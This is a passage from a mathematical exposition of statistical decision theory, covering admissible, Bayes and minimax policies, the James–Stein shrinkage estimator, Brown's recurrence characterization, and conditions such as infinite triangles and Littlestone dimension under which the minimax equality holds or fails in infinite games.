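Without continuity, an admissible policy may not be Bayes even if the set of contexts is compact. Suppose that contexts run from 0 to 1 and that doing nothing always has a loss of 0. For each positive integer $k$, policy $k$ has a loss of 1 in the contexts strictly between 0 and $1/k$, and a loss of −1 in all other contexts, including context 0. Under any prior, the probability of a context strictly between 0 and $1/k$ approaches 0 as $k$ grows, so some policy $k$ has a negative average loss, and doing nothing is not Bayes. But doing nothing is admissible, because any mixture that includes the other policies has a positive loss in contexts close enough to 0. If each policy $k$ also had a loss of 1 in context 0, matching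 its loss in nearby contexts, doing nothing would be Bayes for the prior that makes context 0 certain.

Compactness prevents a sequence of priors from shifting its weight out of every bounded region, as happens when the priors spread evenly over wider and wider intervals. Without compactness, a policy can come arbitrarily close to being the best reply to later and later priors in such a sequence without being the best reply to any single prior.

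The problem of estimating a normal mean $\theta$ that lies between $-m$ and $m$ meets conditions Wald gave for his version of the theorem, provided that estimates must also stay in that interval. Without the bound on $\theta$, the set of contexts is not compact.

### A normal mean without a bound

Suppose an instrument measures $d$ unknown quantities $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_d$ and gives one reading $X_i$ of each. The errors are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors in the $d$ estimates. The obvious policy is to report the readings, $\delta(x) = x$. Each reading has an expected squared error of 1, so the risk of this policy is $d$ whatever the true values are.

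To show that reporting the readings is minimax, suppose the $\theta_i$ have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. After a reading $x_i$, the updated distribution of $\theta_i$ has mean $\frac{\tau^2}{1+\tau^2}x_i$ and variance $\frac{\tau^2}{1+\tau^2}$. The Bayes policy reports this mean, and its average risk is

$$\frac{d\,\tau^2}{1+\tau^2}.$$

For $d = 1$ this is 0.5 when $\tau = 1$, 0.990 when $\tau = 10$ and 0.9999 when $\tau = 100$. These averages are all lower bounds on the minimax risk and approach $d$ as $\tau$ grows, so no policy has a worst-case risk below $d$. *Minimax Estimation* calls a sequence of priors like this a least favorable sequence. The minimax equality, which can fail in other infinite problems, holds here with both sides equal to $d$.

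No single prior reaches this value. Let $\varphi$ be the density of the $d$ measurement errors. Under a prior $\pi$, the readings have the density

$$m(x) = \int \varphi(x-\theta)\,d\pi(\theta).$$

The gradient of $\varphi(x-\theta)$ with respect to $x$ is $(\theta - x)\,\varphi(x-\theta)$. Differentiating $m$ and dividing by $m$ therefore gives the updated mean of $\theta$ minus $x$, so the Bayes policy is

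$$\delta_\pi(x) = x + \frac{\nabla m(x)}{m(x)}.$$

If reporting the readings were a Bayes policy, the gradient would be zero everywhere and $m$ would be constant over the whole space. But $m$ is a probability density, so it must integrate to 1, which no constant does over an unbounded space. The Bayes policy for every prior therefore has an average risk strictly below $d$, and there is no least favorable prior.

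The lack of a bound also affects which policies are admissible. If the chooser knew a mean was between $-m$ and $m$, replacing any reading outside the interval with the nearer end would always bring the estimate closer to the truth. Reporting the raw reading would then be inadmissible, even with a very wide interval.

### Improper priors and limits of Bayes policies

If the "prior" spreads its weight evenly over the whole space, then $m$ is constant and the formula for the Bayes policy gives $\delta_\pi(x) = x$. This "prior" is not a probability distribution, because its total weight is infinite. Statisticians call it an *improper prior*, and call an ordinary prior, whose total weight is 1, *proper*.

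One can't choose a policy by comparing average risks under this improper prior. Reporting the readings has a risk of $d$ everywhere, so its total over infinite weight is infinite. But one can still choose an action separately for each observation. A *generalized Bayes policy* picks, for each $x$, the action $a$ that minimizes

$$\int L(\theta, a)\, f(x \mid \theta)\, d\pi(\theta),$$

where $\pi$ may be improper. With a proper prior, choosing one observation at a time leads to the policy with the lowest average risk. With an improper prior this justification is missing, so whether the resulting policy is any good is a separate question.

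We can also extend the Bayes standard by using only proper priors and allowing limits. A policy is a *limit of Bayes policies* if there are proper priors whose Bayes policies approach it at almost every observation. Reporting the readings is such a limit, since $\frac{\tau^2}{1+\tau^2}x$ approaches $x$ as $\tau$ grows.

Duanmu and Roy survey these extensions. In Lawrence Brown's version, every admissible policy is a limit of Bayes policies whose priors each cover only finitely many contexts. This version assumes that every observation is possible in every context, that actions form a closed convex set, and that the loss is strictly convex in the action and grows without limit as actions become more extreme. For exponential families, a large class of models that includes the normal distribution with known variance, similar conditions on the loss imply that every admissible policy is generalized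 Bayes.

These theorems let a chooser ignore policies that are neither generalized Bayes nor limits of Bayes policies, but a policy that is both may still be inadmissible. Improper priors also lead to known paradoxes, which is one reason some researchers prefer finitely additive or infinitesimal probabilities.

### Stein's result

With one or two quantities to estimate, no policy dominates reporting the readings. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that with three or more, some policy does. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, then gave an explicit one:

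$$\delta_{JS}(x) = \left(1 - \frac{d-2}{\|x\|^2}\right)x.$$

Here $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of the squared readings. The policy shrinks all the readings toward zero by a common factor, and shrinks them more when they are small overall.

Stein later found a short way to calculate the risk. Write a policy as $x + g(x)$, where $g$ is the correction to the readings. Expanding the squared error gives $d + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(X-\theta)\cdot g(X)] + \mathbb{E}\|g(X)\|^2$. Integration by parts turns the middle expectation into $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \cdot g(X)]$, where $\nabla \cdot g$ is the divergence, the sum of the rates at which each coordinate of $g$ changes with the corresponding reading. The risk is therefore

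$$d + \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|g(X)\|^2 + 2\,\nabla\cdot g(X)\,\big].$$

For the correction $g(x) = -b\,x/\|x\|^2$, the squared length is $b^2/\|x\|^2$ and the divergence is $-b(d-2)/\|x\|^2$. With $d \ge 3$, the risk is

$$d - \big(2b(d-2) - b^2\big)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\|X\|^2}\right].$$

This is below $d$ in every context if $b$ is between 0 and $2(d-2)$, and lowest at $b = d-2$, which gives the James–Stein policy. With two quantities, the term that lowers the risk is zero.

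James and Stein calculated the remaining expectation exactly. It equals $\mathbb{E}[1/(d-2+2K)]$, where $K$ has a Poisson distribution with mean $\|\theta\|^2/2$. If all the true values are zero, $K$ is always zero and the risk is $d - (d-2) = 2$, however many quantities there are. With ten quantities that all have the same true value, the risks are as follows:

| True value of each quantity | Risk of reporting the readings | Risk of the James–Stein policy |
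|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.21 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.62 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.94 |

Shrinking helps because measurement error makes the vector of readings $X$ too long on average. The expected value of $\|X\|^2$ is $\|\theta\|^2 + d$. When there are many readings, the error vector is nearly at right angles to $\theta$, so $X$ is roughly the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose other sides are $\theta$ and the error. A somewhat shorter vector in the same direction as $X$ therefore ends closer to $\theta$. Brown and Zhao, in *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage*, start from a similar argument by Stein and use the symmetry of the problem to draw it in two dimensions.

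The James–Stein policy reduces the total loss, but not necessarily the loss on each estimate. Suppose nine of the ten true values are 0 and the tenth is about 3.16. The total risk is again 6.21, but the risk is about 0.37 for each of the nine estimates and about 2.88 for the tenth, almost three times the risk of reporting the reading. A chooser who adds up the errors of ten machines should prefer the James–Stein policy, although the owner of the tenth machine should prefer to report the reading. Stein's result does not apply to a chooser who has to protect each owner separately.

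James and Stein showed that similar shrinkage also beats reporting the readings under losses that are suitably smooth, concave functions of the total squared error. They reported that several people had suspected the result depended on squared error, which grows without limit, but some of these losses are bounded. They also stated, without proof, a version that replaces normal errors with uncorrelated errors that have bounded fourth moments.

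The risk of the James–Stein policy never exceeds $d$, so it is also minimax. It ties with the policy it dominates under the minimax standard because their risks become almost equal when the true values are very large. In the similar tie between the finite policies with losses (5, 1) and (5, 4), the losses were equal in one context. Here the James–Stein policy has lower risk in every context, so a chooser who reports the readings accepts higher risk without getting a better guarantee.

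The James–Stein policy is itself inadmissible. If $\|x\|^2$ is below $d-2$, its shrinkage factor is negative, so every estimate has the opposite sign to its reading. Setting the factor to zero in those cases lowers the risk.

### How to prove that a policy is admissible

A policy is inadmissible if even one other policy dominates it, so proving that it is admissible means ruling out every alternative. If the policy is not Bayes for any proper prior, the arguments for finitely many contexts do not help. Colin Blyth found a method that uses a sequence of priors instead of a single prior.

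Suppose that some policy $\delta'$ dominates $\delta$. Risks are continuous in the normal problem, so $\delta'$ must improve on $\delta$ by at least some $\varepsilon > 0$ throughout a small region of contexts. Now take a series of weightings $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ of the contexts. Each has a finite total, which need not be 1, and each gives that region a weight of at least $c > 0$. Under every one of them, the weighted total risk of $\delta'$ is lower than that of $\delta$ by at least $\varepsilon c$. The Bayes policy for $\pi_n$ does at least as well as $\delta'$, so

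$$r(\pi_n, \delta) - \inf_{\delta''} r(\pi_n, \delta'') \;\ge\; \varepsilon c \quad \text{for every } n.$$

If one can find a series for which the left side shrinks to zero, no dominating policy exists and $\delta$ is admissible.

For one normal mean, *Minimax Estimation* uses normal priors of growing variance. Scale each so that its density is $e^{-\theta^2/2\tau^2}$, which stays close to 1 in any fixed region as $\tau$ grows. Its total weight is $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\tau$. With total weight 1, reporting the reading would exceed the Bayes risk by $1/(1+\tau^2)$, so with these weights the excess is

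$$\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\tau}{1+\tau^2},$$

which shrinks to zero. Reporting one reading is therefore admissible.

With two means the same priors fail. The total weight is then $2\pi\tau^2$ and the excess per unit of weight is $2/(1+\tau^2)$, so their product approaches $4\pi$. This does not show that reporting two readings is inadmissible, only that a different series is needed. Brown, George and Xu (2008), in *Admissible Predictive Density Estimation*, describe one that works. The weight at $\theta$ is $j_n(\theta)^2$, where

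$$j_n(\theta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \|\theta\| \le 1,\\[2pt] 1 - \dfrac{\log\|\theta\|}{\log n} & \text{if } 1 \le \|\theta\| \le n,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } \|\theta\| \ge n.\end{cases}$$

The formula for the Bayes policy implies that the excess is the integral of $\|\nabla m\|^2/m$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most $4\int\|\nabla j_n\|^2\,d\theta$, so the excess is small if the weights fall off gently enough. For two means,

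$$4\int \|\nabla j_n(\theta)\|^2\,d\theta = 4\int_1^n \frac{1}{(t\log n)^2}\,2\pi t\,dt = \frac{8\pi}{\log n},$$

which shrinks to zero, though very slowly. For three means, the area of a sphere grows as $t^2$ and cancels the $1/t^2$, so the bound is $16\pi(n-1)/(\log n)^2$ and grows without limit. No other way of tapering the weights can save the proof, because by Stein's result the policy is inadmissible.

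### Brown's characterization

Brown's 1971 paper *Admissible estimators, recurrent diffusions and insoluble boundary value problems* settled, under mild conditions, which policies are admissible in this problem. Every admissible policy is generalized Bayes, so it has the form $x + \nabla m(x)/m(x)$ for a proper or improper prior. If such a policy's correction, $\delta(x) - x$, stays bounded, its admissibility depends on how an imaginary particle moves at random through the space of possible readings. At each point $x$, the particle drifts in the direction of the correction and is also jostled equally in all directions. The policy is admissible exactly when the particle is certain to keep returning to any region around the origin, a property called *recurrence*.

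Reporting the readings involves no correction, so the particle has no drift and follows ordinary Brownian motion. Such a particle keeps returning near its starting point in one or two dimensions, but in three or more it eventually leaves and never comes back. Reporting the readings is therefore admissible in one or two dimensions and inadmissible in three or more.

When the prior treats all directions alike, $m$ depends only on the distance $t$ from the origin, and recurrence reduces to whether

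$$\int_1^\infty \frac{dt}{t^{\,d-1}\,m(t)} = \infty.$$

*A Review of Brown 1971 (in)admissibility results under scale mixtures of Gaussian* (2021) gives a more direct proof of Brown's result for a family of such priors. If the prior weights all points equally, $m$ is constant, and the integral is infinite for $d = 1$ and $d = 2$ but finite for $d \geq 3$. Equal weighting fails in these higher dimensions because it puts too much weight far from the origin, where there is much more space.

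The *harmonic prior*, with density $\|\theta\|^{2-d}$, is just at the limit. Far from the origin, $m(t)$ is close to $t^{2-d}$, so the integrand is close to $1/t$ and the integral is infinite. The policy for this prior is therefore admissible. According to Brown and colleagues, Stein proved that the policy dominates reporting the readings whenever $d \ge 3$, so it is also minimax. But the harmonic prior is improper, so it does not assign probabilities under which the policy minimizes average risk.

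### Minimax policies with proper priors

From five dimensions on, a proper prior can also lead to a minimax policy. William Strawderman proved this in 1971 with a two-stage prior. In the first stage, $\lambda$ is drawn from between 0 and 1 with density $(1-a)\lambda^{-a}$. In the second, each $\theta_i$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$. If the chooser knew $\lambda$, the Bayes policy would be to multiply the readings by $1-\lambda$. Since $\lambda$ is unknown, it multiplies them by 1 minus the expected value of $\lambda$ given the readings.

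One can write this policy as

$$\delta(x) = \left(1 - \frac{h(\|x\|^2)}{\|x\|^2}\right)x,$$

where $h$ increases with $\|x\|^2$ from 0 toward $d+2-2a$. In Stein's formula for the risk, the expression inside the expectation is now

$$\frac{h^2 - 2(d-2)h}{\|x\|^2} - 4h'.$$

It is never positive if $h$ is increasing and stays between 0 and $2(d-2)$. The policy is therefore minimax if $d+2-2a \le 2(d-2)$, which means $a \ge 3 - d/2$. The density of $\lambda$ has a finite integral only if $a < 1$. With four quantities, the first condition requires $a \ge 1$, so no $a$ satisfies both. With five, any $a$ with $1/2 \le a < 1$ does.

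A policy of this kind is admissible because it is the only Bayes policy for a proper prior. Its risk also never exceeds that of reporting the readings. Later work found more such policies. *Proper Bayes Minimax Estimators of the Multivariate Normal Mean Vector* (Strawderman, 1973) extended the result to measurements whose common error variance is unknown. *On the Construction of Bayes Minimax Estimators* (Fourdrinier, Strawderman and Wells, 1998) showed that a multivariate Student-t prior, which gives very large values more probability than a normal prior does, can also give a minimax policy. *Constructing Bayes Minimax Estimators via Integral Transformations* (Fourdrinier, Strawderman and Wells, 2025) derives further examples and gives the same practical reason for wanting them, which is that they combine admissibility with a conservative guarantee on risk.

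No prior is least favorable here, including the priors behind these policies. For ten quantities and $a = 0$, the first stage draws $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1. A chooser who knew $\lambda$ would have an average risk of $10(1-\lambda)$, which averages 5 over $\lambda$. The Bayes policy must work without knowing $\lambda$, so its average risk is at least 5. It is at most 6, because the James–Stein policy has an average risk of 6 under this prior and the Bayes policy does at least as well. Its worst-case risk is 10. With finitely many contexts and free mixing, a minimax policy is always Bayes for some prior under which its average risk equals its worst-case risk. Here, someone who accepts the prior expects a risk of at most 6, and the guarantee of 10 comes from a separate calculation. The guarantee also gives no reason to prefer this prior, since with ten quantities every $a$ from −2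 up to but not including 1 gives a different proper prior and another minimax policy.

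## Infinite classes of policies

The normal-mean problem has infinitely many policies and infinitely many contexts, and the minimax equality still holds. In some other problems with infinitely many of both, the equality fails by as much as the losses allow, because every policy does almost as badly as possible in some context, while for every prior some policy does almost as well as possible. The standard example is a game in which two players each name a number and the larger number wins.

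### Four cases

The table applies when losses are bounded and the chooser can mix policies. The number of policies means the number of pure policies, before any mixing.

| | Finitely many contexts | Infinitely many contexts |
|---|---|---|
| **Finitely many policies** | The equality holds, and both a minimax mixture and a least favorable prior exist. | The equality holds and a minimax mixture exists, but there may be no least favorable prior. |
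| **Infinitely many policies** | The equality holds and a least favorable prior exists, but there may be no minimax policy. | The equality can fail. |

The finite theorem assumes finitely many policies and contexts, but its separating argument works for any number of policies. With finitely many contexts, the equality therefore holds and a least favorable prior exists even if there are infinitely many policies. However, there may be no best policy. In the earlier example where policy $n$ has a loss of $1 + 1/n$ in both contexts, every policy or mixture is dominated by some later policy, so none is admissible, minimax, or Bayes for any prior. This matters little in practice, because the loss of policy 1,000 is only 0.001 above the limit of 1.

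With $k$ policies and infinitely many contexts, the same argument works with the roles exchanged. Each context gives a list of $k$ losses, one per policy, and each prior gives a weighted average of such lists. Let $U$ be the right side of the minimax equality, the highest average loss that priors can force on the best reply, or approach. No prior gives a list in which every entry is above $U$. A hyperplane therefore separates the lists that priors can produce from the region where every entry is above $U$, which gives non-negative weights $w_1, \ldots, w_k$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

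$$\sum_i w_i\, r(\pi, \delta_i) \le U \quad \text{for every prior } \pi.$$

A prior can put all its probability on any single context, so the mixture with these weights has risk at most $U$ in every context. The left side of the equality is therefore at most $U$. It can never be below the right side, so the two sides are equal.

The worst prior may exist only as a limit. For example, if the only policy has loss $1 - 1/m$ in context $m$, its worst-case risk is 1, but its average loss is below 1 under every prior. This requires losses with many different values. Holzman (2023) points out in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* that when every outcome is a win or a loss, $k$ policies can produce at most $2^k$ different patterns of wins and losses. Even with infinitely many contexts, at most $2^k$ then differ in their outcomes, so the problem is equivalent to a finite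 one.

### The larger-number game

Suppose the chooser can name any positive integer $n$, the context can be any positive integer $m$, and the chooser loses 1 if $n < m$ and nothing otherwise.

Take any mixed policy, with probability $w_n$ of naming $n$. These probabilities add up to 1, so for any small $\varepsilon$ there is a number $m$ large enough that

$$w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_{m-1} > 1 - \varepsilon.$$

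In context $m$ the mixed policy loses with probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, so its worst-case risk is 1, as it is for every other mixed policy. Similarly, for any prior over $m$, some number $n$ is so large that the context exceeds it with probability below $\varepsilon$, so the best-response risk is 0. The left side of the minimax equality is therefore 1 and the right side is 0.

Giving large numbers more probability doesn't help. If the chooser names $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, the chance of naming at least 11 is 1/1,024. With probabilities $1/[n(n+1)]$, the chance of naming at least $m$ is $1/m$, which shrinks so slowly that the average number named is infinite. Even so, this chooser wins only once in 1,000 times when the context is 1,000. Only a mixture that gave every finite range of numbers zero probability would avoid the problem, and ordinary probabilities, which are *countably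 additive*, cannot do that, because their sum over all the numbers would be 0 instead of 1. (Some repairs of the equality therefore change what counts as a prior.)

Thomas Ferguson's 1967 textbook contains a version of this game that Duanmu and colleagues use as their counterexample. Contexts and actions are both the fractions $1, 1/2, 1/3, \ldots$, there is no informative observation, and

$$L(\theta, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta < a,\\ 0 & \text{if } \theta = a,\\ -1 & \text{if } \theta > a.\end{cases}$$

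The smaller fraction wins, so the game is equivalent to naming the larger number. For any mixed policy and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some finite set of actions has total probability above $1-\varepsilon$. If $\theta$ is smaller than all of them, the risk is above $(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon = 1 - 2\varepsilon$. Similarly, for any prior, some finite set of contexts has total probability above $1-\varepsilon$, and an action smaller than all of them has an average loss below $-1 + 2\varepsilon$. The worst-case value is therefore 1 and the best-response value is −1.

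Duanmu and colleagues note that every prior is least favorable in this problem, because the best-response value is −1 for all of them. Every mixed policy is also minimax, because all have a worst-case risk of 1, so the minimax standard gives no reason to choose one policy over another.

No policy is admissible in the larger-number game. The policy $n+1$ dominates $n$, because it wins wherever $n$ does and also wins in context $n+1$. Mixed policies are inadmissible too, because adding 1 to every number in a mixture gives a mixture that dominates it. Adding a million also gives a dominating mixture, so the mixtures over numbers above a million form a complete class. The same is true for a billion. A chooser loses nothing by discarding all the policies outside any one of these classes, but no policy belongs to all of them.

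### Capacity and demand

An engineer might face this game when choosing the size of a message buffer for a device that will run at an unknown site. A buffer of size $n$ overflows at any site where a burst of more than $n$ messages can arrive. The engineer knows of no upper limit on burst size and can build a buffer of any finite size. Every buffer then overflows at some site, but for any probability distribution over sites, some buffer almost never overflows.

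Limiting buffers to $N$ messages and bursts to $M$ makes the problem finite and restores the equality. The value is then 0 if $N \ge M$, because the largest buffer can hold any burst, and 1 if $N < M$, because a burst of $M$ messages overflows every buffer. Raising both limits does not bring the engineer closer to an answer for the unlimited problem, because the value still depends only on whether $N \ge M$.

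A cost for capacity restores the equality in a more natural way. Suppose each unit of buffer size adds 0.001 to the loss, an overflow still costs 1, and the engineer may also build no buffer, which always leads to an overflow. Any size above 1,000 costs more than 1 and is worse at every site than building nothing. Only finitely many policies are worth considering, so the equality holds. A mixture with average size $c$ has a worst-case risk of $1 + 0.001c$, which makes building nothing the only minimax policy. The least favorable prior makes every burst size from 1 to 1,000 equally likely. A buffer of size $n \le 1{,}000$ then has an average loss of

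$$0.001n + \frac{1000-n}{1000} = 1,$$

so all these sizes do equally well, including zero. An engineer who thinks that only 1 percent of sites have bursts above 50 would instead build a buffer of size 50 and expect a loss of at most 0.06. The equality holds in this problem, but its minimax policy is no more useful than before.

### Compactness

Holzman recounts that von Neumann's 1928 theorem extended beyond finite games to any continuous function of two variables that is convex in one and concave in the other, where each variable ranges over a compact convex set in a finite-dimensional space. Maurice Sion published one of the theorem's many extensions in 1958. It allows infinite-dimensional spaces and requires only one of the two convex sets to be compact.

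Risk is linear in the mixture and in the prior, so it satisfies the convexity conditions of Sion's theorem. The equality then holds, and a minimax policy exists, if the mixed policies form a compact set and risk is *lower semicontinuous* in the policy. This means that when a sequence of policies approaches a limit, the limiting policy's risk in each context is no higher than the limit of their risks. The equality also holds, and a least favorable prior exists, if the priors form a compact set and risk is *upper semicontinuous* in the prior, which means that risk cannot suddenly drop in the limit. Duanmu and colleagues prove the equality for compact sets of contexts with upper semicontinuous risks. Finite lists always meet these conditions, because the set of mixtures or priors over a finite list is compact and risk is continuous on it.

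In Ferguson's game, the fractions $1, 1/2, 1/3, \ldots$ approach 0, but 0 is neither a context nor an action. If we add 0 as a context and keep the same rule for losses, every action loses to it. A prior that puts all its probability on 0 then forces a loss of 1, so the equality holds with value 1. If we instead add 0 as an action, it beats every context, and the equality holds with value −1. If we add it as both, the new context and the new action tie, and the value is 0. In the buffer problem, these changes amount to adding a site with unlimited bursts, a buffer that never overflows, or both. The equality holds in each case, but its value depends on which of these impossible objects the engineer adds.

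A compact set of contexts does not guarantee the equality if the loss is discontinuous in the context. Suppose we add 0 as a context but give every action a loss of −1 there. The set of contexts is now compact, but the equality fails as before, because each action's loss is 1 in contexts close to 0 and drops to −1 at 0 itself.

The equality can hold without either form of compactness. Suppose policy $n$ has a loss of $1/n - 1/m$ in context $m$. Its worst-case risk is $1/n$, which approaches 0 as $n$ grows. Under a fixed prior, its average loss approaches the negative of the average of $1/m$ as $n$ grows, and this limit approaches 0 as the prior shifts toward larger $m$. Both sides of the equality are therefore 0. But no minimax policy exists, because every mixture of policies has a positive worst-case risk, and no least favorable prior exists, because under every prior some policy has a negative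 average loss. Compactness on either side, in the sense that Sion's theorem requires, would guarantee that one of the two exists, so neither side is compact in that sense.

### Triangles in win-or-lose problems

Compactness is awkward to check when policies and contexts have no natural notion of distance. For problems in which each policy either works or fails in each context, one can instead look for a pattern in the table of losses. Here is a corner of the table for the buffer problem, with 1 for an overflow:

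| | Burst of 2 | Burst of 3 | Burst of 4 | Burst of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Size 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Size 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Size 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A selection of $k$ policies and $k$ contexts forms a *triangular submatrix* of size $k$ if we can number them so that policy $i$ fails in context $j$ exactly when $i \le j$. An *infinite triangle* is an infinite sequence of policies and an infinite sequence of contexts with the same property. A *subproblem* consists of some of the policies and some of the contexts.

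The main condition in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) is that no triangle in the table is larger than some fixed $k$. The minimax equality then holds, even with infinitely many policies and contexts. The paper also proves that, for tables with a finite *VC dimension*, the equality holds in every subproblem if and only if the table contains no infinite triangle. The VC dimension is the largest number of contexts on which the policies produce every possible pattern of successes and failures. It is 1 for buffers, since no buffer handles a burst of 5 but overflows on a burst of 3.

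One direction is immediate, because an infinite triangle is the larger-number game. For the other, suppose the worst-case value $\beta$ is higher than the best-response value $\alpha$. Hanneke and colleagues build a sequence that alternates between mixtures of policies and priors:

- Each new mixture has a risk of at most $\alpha + (\beta-\alpha)/3$ in every context used so far.
- Each new prior gives an average loss of at least $\beta - (\beta-\alpha)/3$ to every policy used so far.

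Such choices exist because only finitely many contexts or policies have appeared at each stage, so the finite theorem applies. The finite VC dimension means that each mixture and each prior needs at most a fixed number of equally weighted entries, so only finitely many tables of successes and failures can arise between a mixture and a prior. Ramsey's theorem then gives an infinite subsequence in which the table depends only on whether the mixture or the prior came later. Average losses are higher when the prior came later, so at least one position in the table has a failure in that case and a success when the mixture came later. Taking the policy and the context at that position from alternate steps of the subsequence gives an infinite triangle.

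A bound on the size of triangles is sufficient for the equality to hold in every subproblem, but not necessary. Suppose a machine of weight $n$ breaks any floor that can bear less than $n$, and weights and floor limits can be any positive integers. The table contains triangles of every finite size, since any finite number of machines and floors can be listed in descending order. But it contains no infinite triangle, which would need an infinite descending sequence of positive integers. The equality holds in every subproblem because the lightest available machine is at least as good as the others on every floor. With buffers, by contrast, the best choice would be the largest buffer, which does not exist.

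### The Littlestone dimension

Hanneke and colleagues also give a sufficient condition in terms of the *Littlestone dimension*, which comes from online learning theory. The dimension is the largest $d$ for which one can plan $d$ questions of the form "does the policy fail in this context?", with each choice of context depending on the earlier answers, so that each of the $2^d$ possible sequences of answers fits some policy.

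With buffers of sizes 1 to 8, one can first ask about a burst of 5, then 3 or 7, and finally 2, 4, 6 or 8, depending on the earlier answers. Each of the eight sequences of answers matches exactly one buffer, so the dimension is 3. Doubling the number of sizes allows one more question, so the dimension is infinite when all sizes are available.

For comparison, suppose the chooser must pick one of infinitely many radio channels, exactly one of which is jammed. Policy $n$ fails only in context $n$. If the answer to a question about channel 5 is "fails", the policy must be policy 5, so no later question can have two possible answers. The Littlestone dimension is therefore 1. The dimension is finite exactly when the size of triangles is bounded, so the equality holds in this problem and all its subproblems.

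Hanneke and colleagues call this game "Guess My Number" and use it to show that policies can approach the best value without any policy reaching it. Choosing evenly among $N$ channels has a risk of at most $1/N$ for any $N$, so both sides of the equality are 0. But every mixture gives some channel positive probability, which makes its worst-case risk positive, so no policy is minimax. Every policy is still admissible, because a mixture's risks are its weights, which add up to 1, so lowering one means raising another. In the larger-number game, by contrast, every policy is minimax and none is admissible.

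The channel problem also has admissible policies that are not Bayes. A mixture that uses every channel is admissible, but it could be Bayes only if all channels were equally likely to be jammed. With infinitely many channels, no prior can make them all equally likely, so the mixture is not Bayes for any prior, even though the minimax equality holds.

### Removing the VC condition

Holzman proved that the VC condition is unnecessary. In any win-or-lose problem, the equality holds in every subproblem if and only if there is no infinite triangle. For example, a chooser might have one policy for each non-empty finite set of contexts, which fails exactly in that set. These policies produce every pattern of successes and failures on any finite list of contexts, so the VC dimension is infinite. But the equality still holds in every subproblem, because a policy in an infinite triangle must fail in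 infinitely many contexts and each of these fails in only finitely many.

Holzman lists four conditions that each rule out an infinite triangle and are easier to check:

- Every policy fails in only finitely many contexts.
- In every context, only finitely many policies work.
- For some number $k$, no policy works in more than $k$ contexts.
- For some number $k$, no context defeats more than $k$ policies.

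The result still holds if there are finitely many exceptions. The buffer problem comes close to meeting the last two conditions but fails both. Each buffer works for finitely many burst sizes, and each burst size causes finitely many buffers to fail, but neither number has a fixed upper limit.

The equality can hold in every subproblem only if the problem contains no infinite triangle. A single problem can contain one and still satisfy the equality if its table also includes, for example, a site where every buffer overflows. Requiring the equality in every subproblem suits a chooser who expects the lists of policies and contexts to change, since removing that site would make the equality fail.

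Another of Holzman's examples shows that the equality can fail even when no policy has a better successor. Contexts are red or blue, and those of each color are numbered $1, 2, 3, \ldots$. For every $n$, one policy works in red contexts 1 to $n$ and in blue context $n$, and another works in blue contexts 1 to $n$ and in red context $n$. No policy works everywhere that a different one does, so all the pure policies are admissible. Each works in only finitely many contexts, so every mixture has a worst-case risk of 1. But any prior gives one color a probability of at least 1/2, and a policy for that color with a large enough $n$ has an average loss of at most about 1/2. A prior that divides its weight equally between the colors and spreads it evenly over many contexts can keep the best reply's average loss close to 1/2. The two sides of the equality are therefore 1 and 1/2.

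### Graded losses

*Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning* (Daskalakis and Golowich, 2022) extends the result to losses anywhere between 0 and 1, which is useful because failures are often a matter of degree. In its triangles, all losses on one side of the diagonal are within $\beta$ (the *tightness*) of a high level, all losses on the other side are within $\beta$ of a low level, and the two levels differ by at least $\alpha$ (the *margin*). An infinite triangle of this kind produces a subproblem in which the two sides of the equality differ by at least $\alpha - 2\beta$.

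They assume that the table has a finite *fat-shattering dimension* at every scale. This version of the VC dimension counts a pattern only if the losses lie above or below chosen levels by a minimum amount, the scale. Under this assumption, the equality holds in every subproblem if and only if no infinite triangle has margin $\alpha$ and tightness $\alpha/C$ for any $\alpha > 0$, where $C$ is a fixed constant greater than 2. A finite *sequential* fat-shattering dimension at every scale, the graded counterpart of a finite Littlestone dimension, is sufficient by itself. Holzman reports that Hanneke has since removed the fat-shattering assumption for all bounded losses. Hanneke's condition excludes every infinite triangle in which the losses on the failing side all exceed those on the other side by some fixed margin.

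Making the loss depend on the size of the overflow does not necessarily help the engineer. Suppose the loss is the fraction of a burst that the buffer cannot hold, $1 - n/m$ when $n < m$. Take buffers of sizes $100, 100^2, 100^3, \ldots$ and bursts of $100^2, 100^3, 100^4, \ldots$. Every loss in this part of the table is either 0 or at least 0.99, and the two kinds form an infinite triangle. The worst-case value is still 1 and the best-response value is still 0. If the loss from an overflow at a site with bursts of $m$ were instead $1/m$, the loss with a buffer of size $n$ would never exceed $1/(n+1)$, and both values would be 0. So the two values can be equal even with unlimited demand if the loss from an overflow shrinks as demand grows.

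The conditions compare as follows:

| Condition | Losses | Sufficient for the equality? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many policies or finitely many contexts | Bounded | Yes | No |
| Compact set of mixtures or of priors, with semicontinuous risk | Bounded | Yes | No |
| Finite Littlestone dimension, or equivalently a bound on the size of triangles | 0 or 1 | Yes, in every subproblem | No |
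| No infinite triangle | 0 or 1 | Yes, in every subproblem | Only for the equality in every subproblem |
| No infinite triangle with a fixed margin | Bounded | Yes, in every subproblem | Only for the equality in every subproblem |

### Learning from failures after deployment

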